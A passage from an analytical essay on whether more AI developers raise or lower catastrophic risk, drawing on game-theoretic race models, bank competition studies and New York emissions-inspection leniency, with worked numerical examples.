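1/(1 − δ) ≥ sN + δs²/(1 − δs).

The left-hand side is the value of pacing forever, measured in equal shares of one period's income. The right-hand side is the gain from being the first to race, which gives a developer the whole market for one period and then an equal share of a racing industry for as long as the industry survives.

| Developers | Discount factor needed by price-setting firms | By AI developers, if racing carries a 5% risk each period | If it carries a 20% risk |
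|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.82 |

In this example, the risk of disaster replaces the price war as the punishment. A 20 per cent risk deters racing almost as well as a price war deters undercutting. At 5 per cent, the punishment is mild, and developers must be much more patient to sustain pacing. With no risk, they would lose nothing by racing for ever, so no amount of patience would be enough.

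The result changes if one period's lead is decisive. Suppose a developer that races alone and avoids disaster keeps the whole market for ever, with no further danger. Its rivals then cannot punish it, so patience no longer matters. Racing alone wins the whole market with probability 1 − p, while pacing guarantees a share of 1/N, so developers keep pacing only if p is at least 1 − 1/N. The price-setting game has the same threshold, but for the discount factor instead of the danger. The risk of disaster would have to be at least 50 per cent to deter two developers from racing, and at least 80 per cent to deter five.

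Repeated dealings therefore make it more plausible that a few competitors could pace themselves, as the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do under the threat of a permanent race. But they are also a reason not to add another competitor. Repeated dealings may not help even two rivals pace themselves. Root finds that, in a model of the United States and China, they strengthen the incentives to compete.

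Cooperation to slow development also conflicts with the argument that competition shrinks the prize. Developers patient enough to slow down together may also be able to keep their prices high, which would enlarge the prize and the temptation to race for it. Gan distinguishes standards for the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but notes that even the safety meetings planned under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

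In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate a limit on the probability of disaster with two firms. The limit holds in every equilibrium because a firm can always pause and rely on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. A pause might achieve less with several rivals, since any one of them could carry on. A useful test would extend the model to three or more firms. Comparing the limits for two and three firms would show how much an added rival matters, without our having to predict which equilibrium the firms play.

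### Entry and exit

Most race models fix the number of developers and describe how fast they go. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model does this too, and suggest one in which competitors choose how much to spend and may stay out of the race. They point out that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

Companies that can choose whether to enter a market may do so because they expect a race. Suppose two developers pace themselves, each spending 20 on research, and their customers have little reason to switch. A newcomer could win business worth only 10, which doesn't cover an entry cost of 15. But if the two start racing for a prize of 300, new systems open the whole market to competition. In the basic contest, each of N racers expects a net gain of 300/N² before the entry cost, which is 18.75 with four racers and 12 with five. Two newcomers therefore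 enter, bringing the total to four, and a third stays out.

The table assumes, as before, that each unit of spending adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk.

| What companies expect | Developers | Total spending | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 2 | 40 | 4% |
| Racing, with entry blocked | 2 | 150 | 15% |
| Racing, with entry open | 4 | 225 | 22.5% |

Risk is 18.5 percentage points higher in the industry of four than in the industry of two, but the two additional developers account for only 7.5 of those points. The other 11 come from the change in expectations that led them to enter. If a regulator blocked entry without changing those expectations, risk would be at the level in the middle row, not the first.

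A slow industry can also attract entrants. If a newcomer could join the pacing developers and share the 300 equally, it would receive 100 and spend 20, leaving far more than the cost of entry. Companies would keep entering until pacing became unstable. So developers that pace need something to limit entry, such as loyal customers or a licensing system, unless their agreement can stay stable as newcomers join.

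By contrast, the argument about a shrinking prize is stronger if racers can leave. Suppose they must pay the 15 again for each generation of systems, and competition reduces the prize from 300 to 200. Four racers would then earn 12.5 each before paying the 15, so one would leave. Total spending would fall from 225 to 133. If all four had to stay, it would fall only to 150.

Entry and exit make it harder for either side of the argument to draw conclusions from the number of developers alone. They weaken the hopeful claim mainly because a successful slowdown would attract the newcomers most likely to end it. To test the claim, a model would have to include a cost of entry, companies that form expectations about whether the industry will race, and a rule for what happens to the chips and staff of companies that leave. If rivals buy the chips and hire the staff, fewer companies could do the same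 amount of research.

### Which rival joins

Most race models treat an added developer as a copy of the others. In the earlier game, the prize is 3, the stake is 1, and any racing carries a 70 per cent risk of disaster. Two developers, A and B, can either both race or both pace, and A will pace only if it thinks B is at least 26 per cent likely to pace. A third developer, C, could change this in several ways, depending on its character.

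| Third developer | Is pacing by A and B still an equilibrium? | Trust A needs in order to pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 26% in B |
| Certain to pace | Yes | 36% in B |
| Decides as A and B do | Yes | 58% in each rival |
| Certain to race | No | No level is enough |

If C always races, A gets 0.3 by pacing, because it has a 30 per cent chance of keeping its stake and no chance of the prize. It gets 0.75 by racing if B paces and 0.6 if B also races. B reasons the same way, so both race. The pacing equilibrium disappears because their restraint no longer prevents the danger and still means giving up the prize, not because either has become more reckless.

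A newcomer that is certain to pace makes pacing easier for A and B than an ordinary newcomer would, but they may still race if they distrust each other. They also need slightly more trust in each other to pace than they did before it arrived, because it takes a share of the prize when everyone paces.

Suspecting that C is reckless may not be enough to start a race. If the risk of disaster is 70 per cent and A trusts B, A will pace as long as it thinks the chance that C always races is no more than 64 per cent. That limit drops to about 23 per cent if the risk of disaster is 55 per cent.

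A reckless newcomer also has less influence when every racer adds its own danger. In the original small game, with a stake and prize of 100 and a 40 per cent hazard from each racer, A gets 60 if it holds back while only C races, and 54 if it joins in. A and B therefore hold back, and total risk stays at 40 per cent instead of the 78 per cent it would reach if all three raced. Whether one reckless company can start an industry-wide race depends on how much danger the others believe they would add.

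Developers may also disagree about the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate the equilibria of their two-player race when each player must choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. Racing is the only equilibrium if the maximum risk of a setback is below 51.5 per cent, playing safe is the only one above 92.1 per cent, and both are equilibria in between. One player's expected earnings are:

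| This player's choice | If the rival is always Safe | If the rival is always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe, with a maximum risk of 40% | 73 | 41 |
| Always Unsafe, with a maximum risk of 70% | 36 | 20 |

A player who puts the maximum risk at 40 per cent does better by playing Unsafe whatever the rival does. One who puts it at 70 per cent would rather match the rival's choice. If these two meet and know each other's views, both play Unsafe, even though the more worried player would have played Safe against an equally worried rival. A developer that always races may therefore just be more optimistic about the risk than its rivals, rather than malicious or careless.

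The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is this optimistic. Suppose each developer's estimate of the danger is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and 60 per cent, independently of the others. The lowest estimate averages 20 per cent with two developers, 15 per cent with three and 10 per cent with five. The companies that see the least danger also have the most reason to join the race, which makes the problem worse.

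How much a competitor cares about avoiding a disaster matters in a similar way. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that democracies may care more about this than autocracies. In their model, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to the autocracy cutting corners.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between a moratorium and a race. Racing makes a player faster, but its AI then has only an 85 per cent chance of being safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

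Suppose that the frontrunner would win 80 per cent of the time under a moratorium, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that a disaster is worth zero. Suppose also that a player who races while the other does not multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. Breaking the moratorium then raises the frontrunner's chance of winning from 80 to 95 per cent, and the laggard's from 20 to 53 per cent. The frontrunner breaks it only if W is above 0.97, but the laggard does so if W is above 0.24. An industry leader may therefore sincerely favour a slowdown that a newcomer would gain by breaking.

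A new company founded to make AI safer could speed up the race. In Tan's model, a player that believes it is the more careful one has an additional reason to deploy first, and Tan expects differences in spending on safety research to create this belief.

On balance, these differences weaken the claim that competition lowers risk, unless somebody can select the entrants. A reckless company can make pacing impossible, and adding a cautious one doesn't guarantee it. Testing the claim properly would require a model where developers differ in capability, beliefs and stakes, with one type added at a time. If several identical developers were replaced with different ones all at once, the model couldn't show which kind of rival increases the risk.

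### What rivals know about one another's progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to Armstrong's model and apply it to two states. A state whose score (its capability minus its safety level) is higher by d wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−md)),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6 and 88 per cent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model becomes Armstrong's.

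The paper compares the same three cases as Armstrong: no information, private information (each state knows only its own capability) and public information. As before, the danger comes mainly from weak states when information is private and from closely matched states when it is public.

Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information, and cutting corners then benefits a developer only if leads are decisive. With enmity at 0.9 and μ, the importance of capability, at 1.44, the paper's formula for this case gives no risk when m, the decisiveness of a lead, is below about 4.8. The risk is 5 per cent when m is 6, and 20 per cent in the limit where the higher score always wins.

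Which of the other two cases is safer depends on how decisive a lead is. With the same values, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. When luck plays a large part, a slight lead is worth less, so even closely matched states stop cutting corners. States that don't know their position in the race adjust less, because they might be behind. Armstrong's warning about openness therefore applies mainly to races where a small lead decides the winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect such races late in development, once everyone knows what it takes to succeed.

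Two Cold War races illustrate the cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States rapidly built up its own missiles in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. But after the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew that it was only slightly behind, and it launched its own satellite within four months. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

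Luck also limits the harm that added rivals do. Extending the model to N equally capable developers, with enmity at 1, gives a safety level of N/(m(N − 1)), capped at 1. When m is 2.5, the risk is 20 per cent with two developers, 40 per cent with three and 50 per cent with five, and it never exceeds 60 per cent. In Armstrong's no-information case, a race that also starts at 20 per cent with two developers reaches 68 per cent with five and keeps rising towards 100 per cent.

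That reassuring result depends on the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, each state cuts its own safety effort because its rival gets part of the benefit. If both count equally, the risk in the no-information case rises from 20 to 56 per cent.

Stafford and colleagues assume that both sides can see each other's progress, and ask how the gap between them affects the danger. A player has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version, which is less likely to cause a disaster because the player understands it better. A player at the top level faces no danger, which gives everyone a reason to wait.

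A laggard with little chance of winning waits, so the race is fairly safe. A laggard that has a real chance of winning and badly wants to avoid losing deploys its best technology before it understands it. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. A close race is therefore safer than an unequal one when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, but more dangerous when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak.

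The same reasoning implies that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples with low enmity, both players always deploy their most powerful versions when the risk is below about 17 per cent per attempt. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits. Above 20 per cent, the leader also waits while it is ahead, and both choose the weaker version if they draw level. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore encourage the deployments that the higher risk had prevented.

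In a three-player version of the model, one leader with two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor. A three-way tie is safest when enmity is high and that technology is good, and two leaders with one laggard can be safest in between. This suggests that a distant third company might add little danger, but one close enough to gamble could add a lot and push the leaders to hurry too.

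This comparison holds the number of players at three, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding another. Stafford and colleagues conjecture that more competitors would increase the danger when secrets are hard to keep, because each would have less hope of winning by waiting for a safe version.

Results from standard race models also cover only the safest equilibrium when there are several. The difference between the safest and most dangerous equilibria is largest when the temptation to cut corners is moderate, because each player then holds back only if it expects the other to do so. Adding a rival might leave the safest equilibrium unchanged but make the players much less likely to reach it.

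Private information therefore supports the hopeful claim only in races where luck matters, the newcomer is visibly far behind, and the newcomer's failures can't harm everyone. It weakens the claim where a hidden or closely matched newcomer makes the others fear that they are losing. A model that separates these cases would need at least three developers who know each other's progress only imperfectly and choose how much to reveal. It would also have to show how the dangerous equilibria, as well as the safest one, change when another developer joins.

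## What banking and inspection markets show

Nobody can measure how adding an AI developer changes the risk of a disaster that has never happened, but economists have measured how competition affects risk in other industries. Banking is the closest comparison, because one bank's failure can spread losses and panic to other banks. Vehicle inspection shows what happens when customers prefer the company with lower standards.

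### Banks with less to lose

A bank's charter is its licence to operate, and its charter value is what the owners expect to earn from that licence in future. They lose that value if the bank fails. The US government insured deposits at a fixed rate, however risky the bank, which gave owners a reason to gamble with depositors' money. Yet the system worked well for most of fifty years, and major problems appeared only in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, hypothesizes that competition had eroded charter values, so banks bought riskier assets and held less capital, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses first.

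Suppose a bank has 100 to lend, with 95 coming from insured deposits and 5 from its owners. Ignoring interest on deposits, a safe set of loans is certain to be worth 102, which leaves the owners 7. A risky set will be worth 110 with 80 per cent probability and 60 otherwise. The risky set is worth less on average, but the owners get 15 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so they get 12 on average. If it fails, the insurer pays depositors the missing 35.

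The gamble therefore gains the owners 5 but gives them a 20 per cent chance of losing the charter. They avoid the gamble if the charter is worth more than 25. If competition cut the charter's value from 40 to 20, owners who had avoided the gamble would take it.

A 1988 version of Keeley's paper tests the idea on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Keeley measures charter value by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their value in its accounts. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less to borrow from large uninsured depositors, who could lose money if the bank failed.

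González, in *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, finds a similar link between charter value and risk among 251 banks in 36 countries. There, stricter regulation rather than competition made charters less valuable, and banks took more risk. A rule that makes a business less profitable can therefore make its owners less careful.

An AI developer's stake corresponds to a bank's charter. Competition can shrink both the stake and the prize, with opposite effects on pacing. In the small game with two developers, if the prize and each stake are 100, pacing is an equilibrium when the hazard is at least 25 per cent. Halving only the prize lowers this threshold to 17 per cent, halving only the stakes raises it to 33 per cent, and halving both leaves it unchanged. Cheaper AI services would make pacing easier only if they reduced the prize by a larger fraction than they reduced the value of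 developers' existing businesses.

A stake also gives a developer less reason for caution than a charter gives a bank. A careful bank usually keeps its charter when a reckless competitor fails, but a careful developer could lose everything in a disaster that a rival caused.

### Borrowers who pay less

Keeley's account has banks choosing their own risks, but in practice much of the risk comes from what borrowers do with the money. Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) argue in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* that this can reverse Keeley's conclusion, so that banks become riskier as their markets become more concentrated.

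A company borrows 100 and can choose between two projects. One returns 120 for certain. The other has a 70 per cent chance of returning 125 and otherwise returns nothing, in which case the company defaults.

| Interest on the loan | Company's expected profit from the safe project | From the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.5 |

Higher interest reduces the expected profit from the safe project more than from the risky one, because the company always repays the loan for the safe project but pays interest on the risky one only 70 per cent of the time. The company therefore chooses the risky project when a bank with little competition charges 10, and the safe one when competition lowers the rate to 6.

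An equivalent is hard to find among AI developers' customers. A business that paid less for an AI system might spend the savings on human review of the system's output, or have more profit to protect from a serious mistake. But it would probably also use AI for more tasks. And in race models, most of the danger comes from developing powerful systems, which happens before a customer pays anything.

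The developer itself is a better match for the borrower. An AI company that owes lenders a large part of its future income gains less from steady success and may prefer a gamble. Competition among *lenders* could make such a company more careful by reducing what it owes. That would be a reason to want more sources of finance, not more AI developers, and cheaper finance would also let AI companies buy more chips.

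### Two effects and a U-shape

Lower interest rates make borrowers safer, but they also reduce what a bank earns from the borrowers who repay. That income covers the losses on those who don't. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, show that once a model includes both effects, the risk of failure generally falls at first as competition increases, then rises.

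A simplified example shows why. Suppose a bank's margin on a loan, the interest it earns above its costs, is 20 per cent divided by the number of banks. The average default rate is 0.2 per cent plus 0.4 times the margin, because more expensive loans encourage riskier projects. Each default costs the bank half the loan. The bank loses money and fails if the share of borrowers who default is above m/(m + 0.5), where m is the margin. The default rate varies from year to year, and the chance that it exceeds k times its average is e^(−k).

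With four banks, the margin is 5 per cent and the average default rate is 2.2 per cent. A bank fails if defaults pass 9.1 per cent, or about 4.1 times the average, and the chance of that is 1.6 per cent.

| Banks | Average default rate | Default rate above which a bank fails | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 28.6% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
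| 2 | 4.2% | 16.7% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 19% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 54% |

As the number of banks rises from one to four, defaults fall faster than each bank's ability to absorb them, so each bank becomes safer. From four to twenty, that ability shrinks faster than defaults do, so each bank becomes riskier. If all of a bank's borrowers always defaulted together, no margin would be large enough to save it. Competition would then change the bank's risk only through its effect on borrowers, and more competition would always make the bank safer.

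The last column assumes that banks fail independently. It rises throughout, even where each bank is becoming safer, because there are more banks that might fail. If a slump always made every bank fail at once, the column would match the one before it and also be U-shaped. So even a real U-shape in banking wouldn't imply that a second or third AI developer lowers aggregate risk. For that to follow, developers' accidents would also need a common cause, such as a flaw in a method they all use.

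Profit margins play a partly similar role in AI. A developer with healthy profits can afford to delay a release or keep a large safety team, while one that is short of money may feel it can't. But a bank's profits directly cover its losses, whereas an AI company's profits reduce the danger only if the company chooses to spend them on caution.

### Mixed evidence from banks

Boyd and de Nicoló called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed", and it has remained mixed in later studies. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, blame poor measurement, arguing that most earlier researchers had a good measure of risk or of competition, but not both.

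*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007) covers about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks facing more competition had a lower estimated probability of failure, the opposite of what Keeley's argument predicts.

Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2012), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, studied 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries. They found that banks with more market power had riskier loans, as Boyd and de Nicoló would expect, but were safer overall, partly because they held more capital. Both mechanisms could therefore operate in the same bank.

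Some evidence also supports a U-shape. Samantas (2013), in *Bank competition and financial (in)stability in Europe*, examined banks in the European Union between 2002 and 2010 and found that soundness rose with market power up to a point, then fell. The period includes the financial crisis, when governments rescued many banks, so the finding may not apply to calmer times.

In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, Havránek and Žigraiová (2015) combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found an overall relationship between competition and stability that was close to zero, even after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results. The estimates varied systematically with the definitions of competition and stability used. For example, a market with three banks can be fiercely competitive, so counting banks and measuring their pricing power may give different answers.

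An average near zero could mean that competition hardly matters, that strong opposing effects cancel out, or that researchers have averaged over a U-shaped relationship in which risk first falls and then rises as competition increases. For AI, this evidence is a reason to doubt that more competitors always raise risk or always lower it, but it doesn't support a confident forecast in either direction.

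### Competing through leniency

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet pollution rules. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car fails is 11 per cent less likely to return to that garage the following year, and a loyal customer may spend far more on repairs than on the test.

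In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for the cars' age, mileage, make and model, and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this increase turned roughly one failure in 80 into a pass. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure without nearby rivals.

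The effect is small on average, but the dirtiest 5 per cent of cars produce about half of all emissions, so wrongly passing a few of them can add a lot of pollution. The first rival seems to raise pass rates about three times as much as the average rival, and pass rates keep rising until there are about six rivals.

Several comparisons suggest that garages were competing for customers by being lenient:

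- **Fleets:** garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, didn't become more lenient when they had neighbours.
- **Luxury cars:** competition had almost no effect on pass rates for these cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.
- **Easier cheating:** a mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, but this also resets some of its self-checks. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 1996 to 2000 and only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.25 points for the older cars and hardly changed it for the newer ones.

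New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones, and Bennett and colleagues conclude that entrants lead the race to the bottom. But entrants without nearby rivals were stricter than established garages, and the estimates suggest they were more lenient only when they had at least five rivals. The researchers inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. They also warn that garages don't choose their locations at random, so the results don't prove that competition caused the leniency.

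Some AI users also prefer laxity. They dislike models that refuse their requests and may move to less restrictive ones, which would work against any race to the top. The clauses that let developers relax their safeguards when a competitor has done so put in writing what the garages seem to have done tacitly.

Garages, however, most closely resemble AI *auditors*. If each developer chooses and pays the outside auditor that the White House accord calls for, auditors that want repeat business will have a reason to be lenient. More auditors would then make the problem worse, regardless of the number of developers. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance, where Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings rose after a third bond-rating agency entered the market. A regulator could weaken the incentive by assigning auditors, since developers could not then switch to a more lenient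 one. The results for newer cars suggest that making tests harder to manipulate would also help.

### Insurance, capital and visible failures

Part of the danger in banking comes from deposit insurance. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* argues that American banks became more competitive but also took considerably more risk, because insurance protected depositors from the consequences. Competition also tends to increase banks' risk-taking more in countries with generous deposit insurance. AI companies have no such scheme, but limited liability similarly leaves the public to bear any damage that a company can't pay for.

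Banking regulators also require owners to put their own money at risk. In the earlier example, if the owners supplied 15 of the 100 instead of 5, the gamble would gain them only 3, and a charter worth more than 15 would keep them careful. No comparable rule makes an AI developer hold more capital as its systems become more dangerous. Without regulation, competition might have affected banks' risk more, so the small average effect in the banking studies may understate how much competition could increase risk in AI.

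Most importantly, banks fail often enough for supervisors to learn from the failures. Regulators also audit garages regularly. New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. A shared AI catastrophe might leave no chance to apply its lessons, and smaller incidents would be useful warnings only if their causes were similar to those of a catastrophe.

None of these studies can show whether competition moved firms from one equilibrium to another. The extra 0.09 points in the garages' pass rate could come from every local market becoming slightly more lenient, or from one market in fifty switching from strict to lenient and raising its pass rate by 4.5 points while the others stayed the same. Keeley's account of the 1980s is similarly ambiguous. Banks might have taken more risk because their charters were worth less, or because they expected their competitors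 to take more.

A temporary crackdown could help to separate the two. Suppose inspectors watched every garage in several towns closely for six months and then left. Pass rates should drift back to the old level if the garages had only one equilibrium, but some towns should stay strict if each garage would keep to the stricter standard as long as it expected the others to. Researchers could then compare towns with two, three and four garages to see whether an extra competitor made the stricter standard less likely to last.
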